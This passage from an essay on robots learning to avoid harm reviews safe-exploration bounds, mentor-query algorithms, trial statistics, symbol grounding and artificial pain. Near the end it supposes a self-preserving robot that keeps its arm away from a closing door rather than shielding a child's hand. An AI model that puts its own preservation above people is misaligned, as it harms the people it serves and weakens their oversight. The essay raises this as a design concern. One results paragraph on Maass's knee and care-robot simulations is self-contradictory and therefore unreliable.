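### One accident for each dangerous action

An agent that can permanently rule out an action may need only a few accidents. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) showed that such an agent can limit its total number of unsafe actions, however long it runs. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to problems where damage may come several steps after the action that caused it.

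In the simplest setting, the agent has a fixed list of actions, each with its own unknown probability of damage. The agent tolerates no damage, so it permanently drops an action the first time that action does damage. An action with a damage probability of p lasts 1/p tries on average.

Suppose the café robot has five ways of carrying a mug, and it stops using a way the first time that way breaks a mug. One way breaks 10% of mugs, another breaks 1%, and the other three never break any. The robot will break exactly two mugs in eliminating both bad ways, and it will use those ways for an average of 10 + 100 = 110 trips. If it picks at random from the ways it has left, eliminating both will take an average of about 413 trips, including those that use the safe ways.

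Two broken mugs is also the minimum for a robot that must never drop a safe way. The robot can't drop a bad way until it breaks a mug, because until then it looks just like a safe one. The robot also can't be sure it has found all the bad ways, because one that breaks a mug once in 10,000 trips could easily still be on the list.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues because it assumes a much simpler world. The probabilities of damage never change, so an action the robot has dropped won't become safer later. The robot also survives every accident. If an action destroyed the robot, one accident would still identify that action, but the robot couldn't use what it had learned.

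If it tolerated no damage, the original café robot would eventually rule out both of its ways of carrying a mug. Castellano and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that tolerates a certain rate of damage and uses a statistical test to decide when an action exceeds that rate.

With a limit of 4%, the test could compare how well the results fit breakage rates of 4% and 2%. Each broken mug adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.69 to a running total, and each intact one subtracts 0.02. The robot drops the action when the total reaches ln(1/0.05) = 3.0. On average, the robot would use the fast way for between 59 and 73 trips and break six or seven mugs before dropping it.

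The test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly dropping an action that breaks 2% of mugs or fewer. The agent can lose optimality this way, since the action it permanently drops could be its best safe one. The test gives no guarantee for actions that break between 2% and 4% of mugs.

When damage can come later, the agent marks an action in a given state as unsafe if it causes damage immediately or leads to a state in which every action is already marked. The marks spread backwards from accidents, like the estimates of the safety critics trained on staged failures. The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe combination of state and action is at most

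(L + 1) × (N / ρ) × log(N + 1)

Here N is the number of combinations, L is the longest delay before damage appears, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. The proof assumes that the agent can try any action in any state at any time. This is easy in a simulator, but a person would have to return a real robot to the starting state, such as the top of a staircase, before each trial.

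The limit is finite but can be large. Castellano and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot in a walled square, with 28,224 combinations of state and action. They trained it for two million episodes, each ending after a collision or 100 steps.

The theorem treats every combination as a separate fact, so a robot that can generalise needs far fewer accidents. The Carnegie Mellon drone didn't have to hit a wall from every position in the room, because its network could apply what it learned from one image to similar ones. But even one accident per dangerous action is too many for a robot whose first accident could injure someone.

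### Asking someone who knows the danger

A teacher can spare the robot those accidents. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's score is its overall probability of avoiding catastrophe, the product of the probabilities at each step. For example, an agent with a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps.

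Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For the proof, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's answer in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 such sections and the agent takes a million steps spread evenly over them. A wrong action causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it would take about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 1 in 77,000.

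The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn in a setting where errors do no lasting harm, and if an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the second condition local generalisation. It is closely related to the smoothness assumption behind the quadrotor experiments.

The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor. Before each action, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor chose that action, and if there isn't one, it asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor's.

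The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of variables that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with one variable would ask for help on about 3% of its first million steps. With four variables it would ask on 25%, and with ten on 53%. To bring the share down to 1% with four variables would take 10^20 steps, or about 50 billion years for a robot that acts 60 times a second.

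Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Their agent starts with no data, and they expect that a set of recordings would greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. This is consistent with HIL-SERL, whose robot arms started from demonstrations and soon needed no corrections in several tasks.

The agent also has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which is hard when danger begins abruptly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at a size of 3 millimetres, they argue, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would count as dissimilar in a good description of the situation. But someone would have to discover the jump before building it into the description.

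Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which leaves all of its exploration to a mentor. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it hands over control less and less often. Mentee is an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, so engineers can only approximate it.

They also compare this approach with blocking, which the Atari experiments used. They prefer blocking when an overseer can recognise every risky action as it comes up, because it interferes less. But a mentor might avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and then not recognise the danger when an agent tries it. A mentor who demonstrates the task only has to avoid such dangers.

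The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues are limited by how good the mentor is. If the café's staff break 2% of the mugs, a robot that matches them will break about 2% too. The model also leaves out learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, such as food poisoning that makes someone more careful about what they eat. It therefore has little bearing on staged spills or pain tests, in which researchers accept minor harm to learn how to prevent worse.

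### How many clean trials a low risk takes

Engineers still need to check how often a robot fails, however it learned to avoid danger, and rare failures take many trials to appear. If an action fails with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

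The café robot would therefore need about 75 trips without a breakage to show that it breaks no more than 4% of mugs, and about 300 to show that it breaks no more than 1%. Showing that it breaks no more than one in a million would take three million such trips, or 82 years at 100 trips a day.

Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good actions. The slow way of carrying a mug breaks the mug on 1% of trips, well within the owner's limit of 4%, but it has only a 47% chance of getting through 75 trips without a breakage. Allowing at most one breakage in 117 trips would give the owner the same assurance about the 4% limit, and the slow way would pass 67% of the time.

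In the stricter test of 300 trips, an action that breaks 1% of mugs has a 5% chance of passing. But if the robot tests 20 actions that each break just over 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes.

The same calculation shows that some of the experiments provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the quadrotor had used the same settings every time, thirty clean flights would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. The robot dog in *Agile But Safe* succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials at some sites, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The robot arms trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials of each task, and could still fail 3% of the time.

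The injury researchers measured force instead of counting injuries, because nobody would let a robot strike 300 people to show that it injures fewer than 1% of them. Measurements such as force or distance show how close the robot came to doing harm even when nothing goes wrong, while a count of failures doesn't distinguish a near miss from a perfectly safe trip.

A simulator can also replace some of the real trials. If engineers trust it enough to count 225 clean simulated trips as real ones, they need only 75 real trips to reach the 300 required for a limit of 1%. But if wet handles cause most breakages and the simulator doesn't include them, the simulated trips are worthless as evidence, and the 75 real trips support no limit lower than 4%.

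## Whether avoiding harm amounts to knowing it

A café robot that carries 300 mugs without breaking one has shown that it can avoid breakages, but it may not know that dropping a mug is harmful. People disagree about what such knowledge would require. Some ask only that a robot predict and avoid harm through its own sensors and actions. Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, object that nothing is harmful to a machine with nothing to lose. Others propose building machines that have something to lose.

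### Sensors instead of definitions

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything if the computer connects them only with other symbols. This is the symbol grounding problem. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) compares it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

A programmer can write "fryer: cost 1" in a cost function, but for the robot "fryer" is only a label. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that, for Harnad, some symbols must have meaning for the system itself. The words in a book don't meet this requirement because they mean something only to readers.

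In Harnad's solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, an object projects a shape onto the system's sensors, which produces an "iconic" representation of the object. The system reduces such representations to "categorical" ones, which keep the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. The categorical representations ground a small set of elementary symbols, which the system can combine to make the rest. For example, a robot that had grounded "hot" and "liquid" could understand "hot liquid" without touching any.

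The Carnegie Mellon drone fits the first half of this account, since its network learned from real impacts to sort camera images into two categories. Its label "unsafe" is therefore connected to collisions, unlike the hazardous circles in Safety Gym. But the drone had only two categories and no way to combine them into new warnings.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's proposal does not solve the problem he posed. The drone illustrates one possible difficulty, because its "unsafe" images came from just before an impact and also from just before the recording ended. Sensors connect the label to certain images but don't determine whether it is about the impact or the end of the recording.

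Another argument is that sensors may be unnecessary. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses the idea that language models place words close together when people closely associate the things they stand for. If so, a robot might learn from text alone that fryers go with burns. It would still need to find out how close its own gripper can get to the oil.

### A machine with nothing to lose

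Enactivists think a robot needs more than a body and sensors to know harm. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) object that someone outside an ordinary robot defines and controls what it values.

Safety Gym illustrates this objection. If Ray and colleagues had rewarded unsafe steps instead of penalising them, the same algorithm would have trained the same robot to seek out hazards, and the robot would have been no worse off. A starving bacterium, by contrast, needs sugar to stay alive, whatever value an observer gives to sugar. Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo argue that things can be good or bad for a living system because it has to keep itself alive.

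By this standard, real crashes do little to show that the drone knows harm. A crash could break its hull, but the damage mattered to the researchers, who made the repairs, and the drone did nothing to maintain itself.

*Living systems*, a reply to the enactivists, accepts that organisms and their environments continually affect each other, but denies that this justifies describing organisms in terms of purposes, as enactivists do. If the reply is right, the bacterium's chemistry explains why it moves towards sugar, and adding that sugar is good for it explains nothing more. This would weaken the contrast between robots and organisms without showing that robots know anything.

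### Robots with artificial pain

The neuroscientists Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio accept that a machine needs something at stake, and they think engineers could provide it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they argue that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation, as organisms do. Organisms pursue this goal through homeostasis, which keeps the body's condition within the limits it needs to survive.

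A robot of this kind would have to sense its own internal state and act to reduce threats to its existence. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that Man and Damasio are optimistic, both because they think soft robotics can supply suitable materials and because of deep learning. In their own article, they propose such machines but do not test one.

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, tested one part of the idea on a robot arm. Haddadin had also worked on the experiments that dropped weights on pig tissue. The model gives the arm a virtual skin 2 centimetres thick, filled with artificial neurons. Each neuron either fires at full strength or stays silent, as human pain receptors do, so a deeper contact makes more of them fire. The controller also responds to the speed of the contact, its pressure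 and how often it recurs. It sorts contacts into four classes:

| Pain | Contact | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, or soft | Continue the task |
| Light | Might harm the robot or interrupt its task | Withdraw smoothly, then return |
| Moderate | Strong collision | Withdraw faster and further, then return |
| Severe | Might damage the robot | Abandon the task and wait for human help |

For the physical test, the researchers used a commercial touch sensor in place of the virtual skin. A person pressed the sensor with a finger at different strengths, and the arm reacted as the table describes. When the sensor lightly touched a cup of nearly boiling water, the arm turned every joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds before returning.

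These are reflexes, so the arm learned nothing from the cup and could touch it again. The researchers chose the thresholds between classes and tuned the size of the reactions partly to keep the arm inside its workspace. None of these settings came from a record of damaged arms, so the arm's pain is not grounded knowledge by the working definition used here. Kuehn and Haddadin also distinguish the nerve signals that warn of injury from the emotional experience of pain, and say they model only the signals.

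### Learning from punishment

A robot can also use a pain signal to learn. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* (2017), Elfwing and Seymour introduced MaxPain, an algorithm that learns separately what to do and what not to do. It keeps two estimates for each action:

Q⁺(s, a) = r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Q⁻(s, a) = r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

Here r⁺ is the reward for the action, and r⁻ is the punishment, written as a negative number. Q⁺ is calculated as if the robot will take the best available action next, and Q⁻ as if it will take the worst. The policy combines the two.

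Suppose the café robot can reach the counter through either of two doorways. Beyond each one, its next step can earn a reward of 1. Beyond the left doorway, it could also move into a fryer, for a punishment of −1. Ordinary Q-learning uses a single estimate and assumes the robot will take the best next action. With γ = 0.9, it values both doorways at 0.9 because the best action avoids the fryer. In MaxPain, Q⁺ is also 0.9 for both, but Q⁻ is −0.9 for the left doorway and 0 for the right, so the robot prefers the right.

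This caution is most useful early in training, when a robot may still turn the wrong way. Elfwing and Seymour report much safer early exploration in a grid world and in a delayed-effects version of the mountain-car problem, a standard simulated test. A skilled robot that never turns into the fryer would gain nothing by avoiding the left doorway.

In MaxPain-type methods, the two estimates affect each other only when the robot combines them to choose an action. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) lets each side influence what the other learns. The method multiplies the goal-seeking policy's preference for an action by the probability that a pain-avoiding policy would choose it. Suppose the goal-seeking side prefers a shortcut to a detour by 3 to 1, while the pain-avoiding policy would take the shortcut 10% of the time. The products are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3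 for the shortcut and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the detour, so the goal-seeking policy takes the shortcut 25% of the time instead of 75%.

Wang and Uchibe tested this on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with five training runs for each method. A standard DQN took the longest routes and collided most often. The new method learned slightly more slowly at first than an earlier MaxPain-type method, but its collision rate was steadier.

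Wang and Uchibe contrast this approach with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent failures instead of learning from them. Their robot has to collide before Q⁻ can help it avoid collisions. Reaching the goal earned 5 points and each collision lost 0.5. This "pain" is much like a constraint cost without a budget, and because the designers chose its size, enactivists could raise the same objection as before.

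### A joint that wears out

A simulated body can also have something to lose in a limited sense, if damage is permanent and shortens the time it can work. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studies agents that each have one such body and cannot tell in advance how quickly it will wear out. In the main example, the body is a floor layer's knee. Its condition M changes as follows:

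M_(t+1) = M_t − d / κ

The knee loses d/κ units a year, where d is the wear caused by the work and κ is the knee's resistance to wear, which the agent never observes. Suppose the knee starts with 30 units and d = 1. It lasts 30 years if κ = 1 and 45 years if κ = 1.5. To measure κ, the agent would have to wear out the joint it is trying to protect.

The agent receives a pain signal that grows with the load on the knee and with the damage already done. It chooses the mix of jobs that pays the most while keeping remembered pain below a limit. The pain stops when the agent changes jobs, so an agent that forgets each day's pain goes back to the harmful job because it pays well.

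| Behaviour | Age when working life ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort throughout | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Protects the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Feels pain, remembers it and changes jobs | 59.6 | 36.1 |

Of 2,000 simulated knees, 69.3% lasted longer with pain and memory, and none wore out sooner. The average gain was 4.4 years, but one year without memory beyond the day. But remembering pain reduced a simulated care robot's service life by 34 months, even though the robot served 323 months with the pain signal and 51 without it.

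When Maass trained an agent beforehand on a population of bodies, the same pain signal added only 0.65 years and lowered output. The agent had already learned from other bodies most of what it would have learned from pain. In this model, first-hand pain matters most to an agent that starts without such knowledge.

Maass compares the agents without pain to people who have lost feeling in a joint and keep putting weight on it after an injury. But the simulated agents have no emotions, and the limit on pain comes from published measurements of how tissue fails. The simulations show that a pain signal can protect a body. Man and Damasio hope for more than this from machines with feelings.

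### Infants at the edge of a drop

Many animals seem to know about dangers that have never hurt them. Adolph (2000) notes in *Specificity of Learning* that chicks and goats avoid large drops without any experience of them. Human infants have to learn to do so, but Adolph found that they did not learn this from falling.

Adolph placed 19 nine-month-old infants at the edge of a gap 76 centimetres deep, with toys on the far side and no safety glass. An experimenter stayed beside them and caught those who fell. On average, the infants had been sitting for 104 days and crawling for 45. Adolph tested each infant in both postures, with gaps up to 90 centimetres wide, and measured the widest gap that the infant could reliably reach across. This averaged 27 centimetres when sitting and 10 when crawling.

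Sitting infants avoided gaps about as often as they would have fallen into them, but crawling infants badly overestimated what they could do. On gaps beyond their limit, infants fell in 19% of trials when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six infants tried to crawl across every gap.

When an infant fell on the first attempt at a gap, Adolph immediately presented the same gap again, and the infants tried to cross it 88% of the time. Minor falls at home made no difference to their caution either. The amount of ordinary, uneventful practice they had at balancing in a posture was a better predictor. A second experiment with 17 infants produced the same results, and eight of the infants fell into the 90-centimetre gap when crawling but not when sitting.

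This is good evidence that an infant can learn to avoid a drop without learning it from falls. It is weaker evidence that falls teach nothing, because the experimenter caught the infants, most fussed only slightly, and each test lasted one session. None had ever had a serious fall, so the results don't show what a painful injury would have taught them.

The sitting infants seem to have learned how far they could lean before losing their balance. They tested this at the edge of the gap by stretching out an arm and pulling it back, rather as SafeOpt tests settings near the edge of its safe set. Crawling infants reached out equally often but still misjudged the gap, so cautious exploration was not enough without practice in that posture.

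In *Cliff or Step*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) later studied infants at an adjustable drop. The Society for Research in Child Development reports that experienced crawlers refused drops too large for them, while new walkers tried to walk off even a 90-centimetre drop. Experienced walkers backed or scooted down risky drops instead of trying to walk, which suggests that they weren't afraid. An infant can therefore act sensibly around a drop without fearing heights. Enactivists could reply that the infant still has a living body to protect, and these experiments can't separate that body's needs from what the infant has learned.

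The psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that monkeys can also learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys react to them fearfully. The monkey's evidence is another animal's reaction, much as an Atari agent's evidence was an overseer's block. By the working definition, the monkey's knowledge is not grounded, because it does not come from a record of a bite. The monkey still seems to know something about snakes, so grounded knowledge can be only one kind of knowledge of danger. But the monkey already had a body that could be bitten and a capacity for fear, which a robot watching the same scene would lack.

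### Damage to the robot and injury to people

A robot that knows how to protect itself might still know nothing about protecting people. Kuehn and Haddadin wanted the arm to protect itself because they thought earlier research had concentrated on human safety. They add that better reflexes may also protect people in a collision. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* treats both kinds of protection as important.

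When a robot arm presses on a person's face, the forces on the arm and the face are equal. A sensor on the arm can therefore measure how hard it is pressing, but not how much damage this does to the face. The limit for a face in the earlier example was 65 newtons, which may do no damage to a metal arm. If engineers set the arm's pain threshold by what harms the arm, the arm could hurt someone well before it withdrew. They could lower the threshold to 65 newtons, but that number would still come from studies of people.

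The robot's safety can also conflict with a person's. Suppose a heavy door is closing on a child's hand and the café robot could block it with its arm. If the robot's overriding goal were self-preservation, it would have a reason to keep its arm out of the way. Man and Damasio's proposal would give the robot a stake in its own survival, but designers would still have to give it a reason to value the child's hand more than its own arm.

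A robot could discover some dangers its designers forgot by monitoring its own condition. If steam from the dishwasher slowly damaged its wrist motor, its movements would get worse, and it could learn to avoid the steam. But this monitoring wouldn't detect the same steam burning a waiter's hand, because the burn wouldn't affect the robot's own condition.

### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test whether artificial pain helps a robot handle unfamiliar hazards. They could train two copies of the same robot on the same collisions, let only one sense strain and heat in its own parts, and then expose both to a new source of damage. Maass, who made a similar comparison in simulation, predicted that a pain signal would help only when a threat was hard to foresee, easy to avoid and damaging if ignored, and a simulated rover gained little from it, as predicted.

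Adolph's method could test whether a robot's knowledge carries over to a different body or load. Suppose the café robot's tray starts to slide in a corner at 1.2 metres per second with one mug on it, and at 0.8 with a tall stack. Researchers would measure both limits first, then record how fast the robot takes the corner with each load. A robot that takes it at 1.1 with either load has learned a speed that works for one mug, while a robot that slows down for the stack before it has ever dropped one has learned something about why trays slide. The filter trained on Skittles bags mostly failed a small test of this kind with M&Ms.

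Man and Damasio's claim can also be partly tested, because they argue that self-preservation matters in a world that is changing and hard to predict. Engineers could build a robot that regulates its own condition and compare it with an ordinary robot in that kind of environment. If the self-regulating robot performed better, the result would support Man and Damasio's design but would not show that the robot had feelings.

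Other disagreements would remain whatever the tests showed. Suppose a robot passed every test with new hazards, new loads and new bodies. Someone who thinks knowledge requires only sensors and successful action could conclude that the robot knew what was dangerous. An enactivist could accept the same results and still deny this if the robot had nothing of its own to lose. Both would expect the robot to behave in the same way, so they disagree about the meaning of "know".
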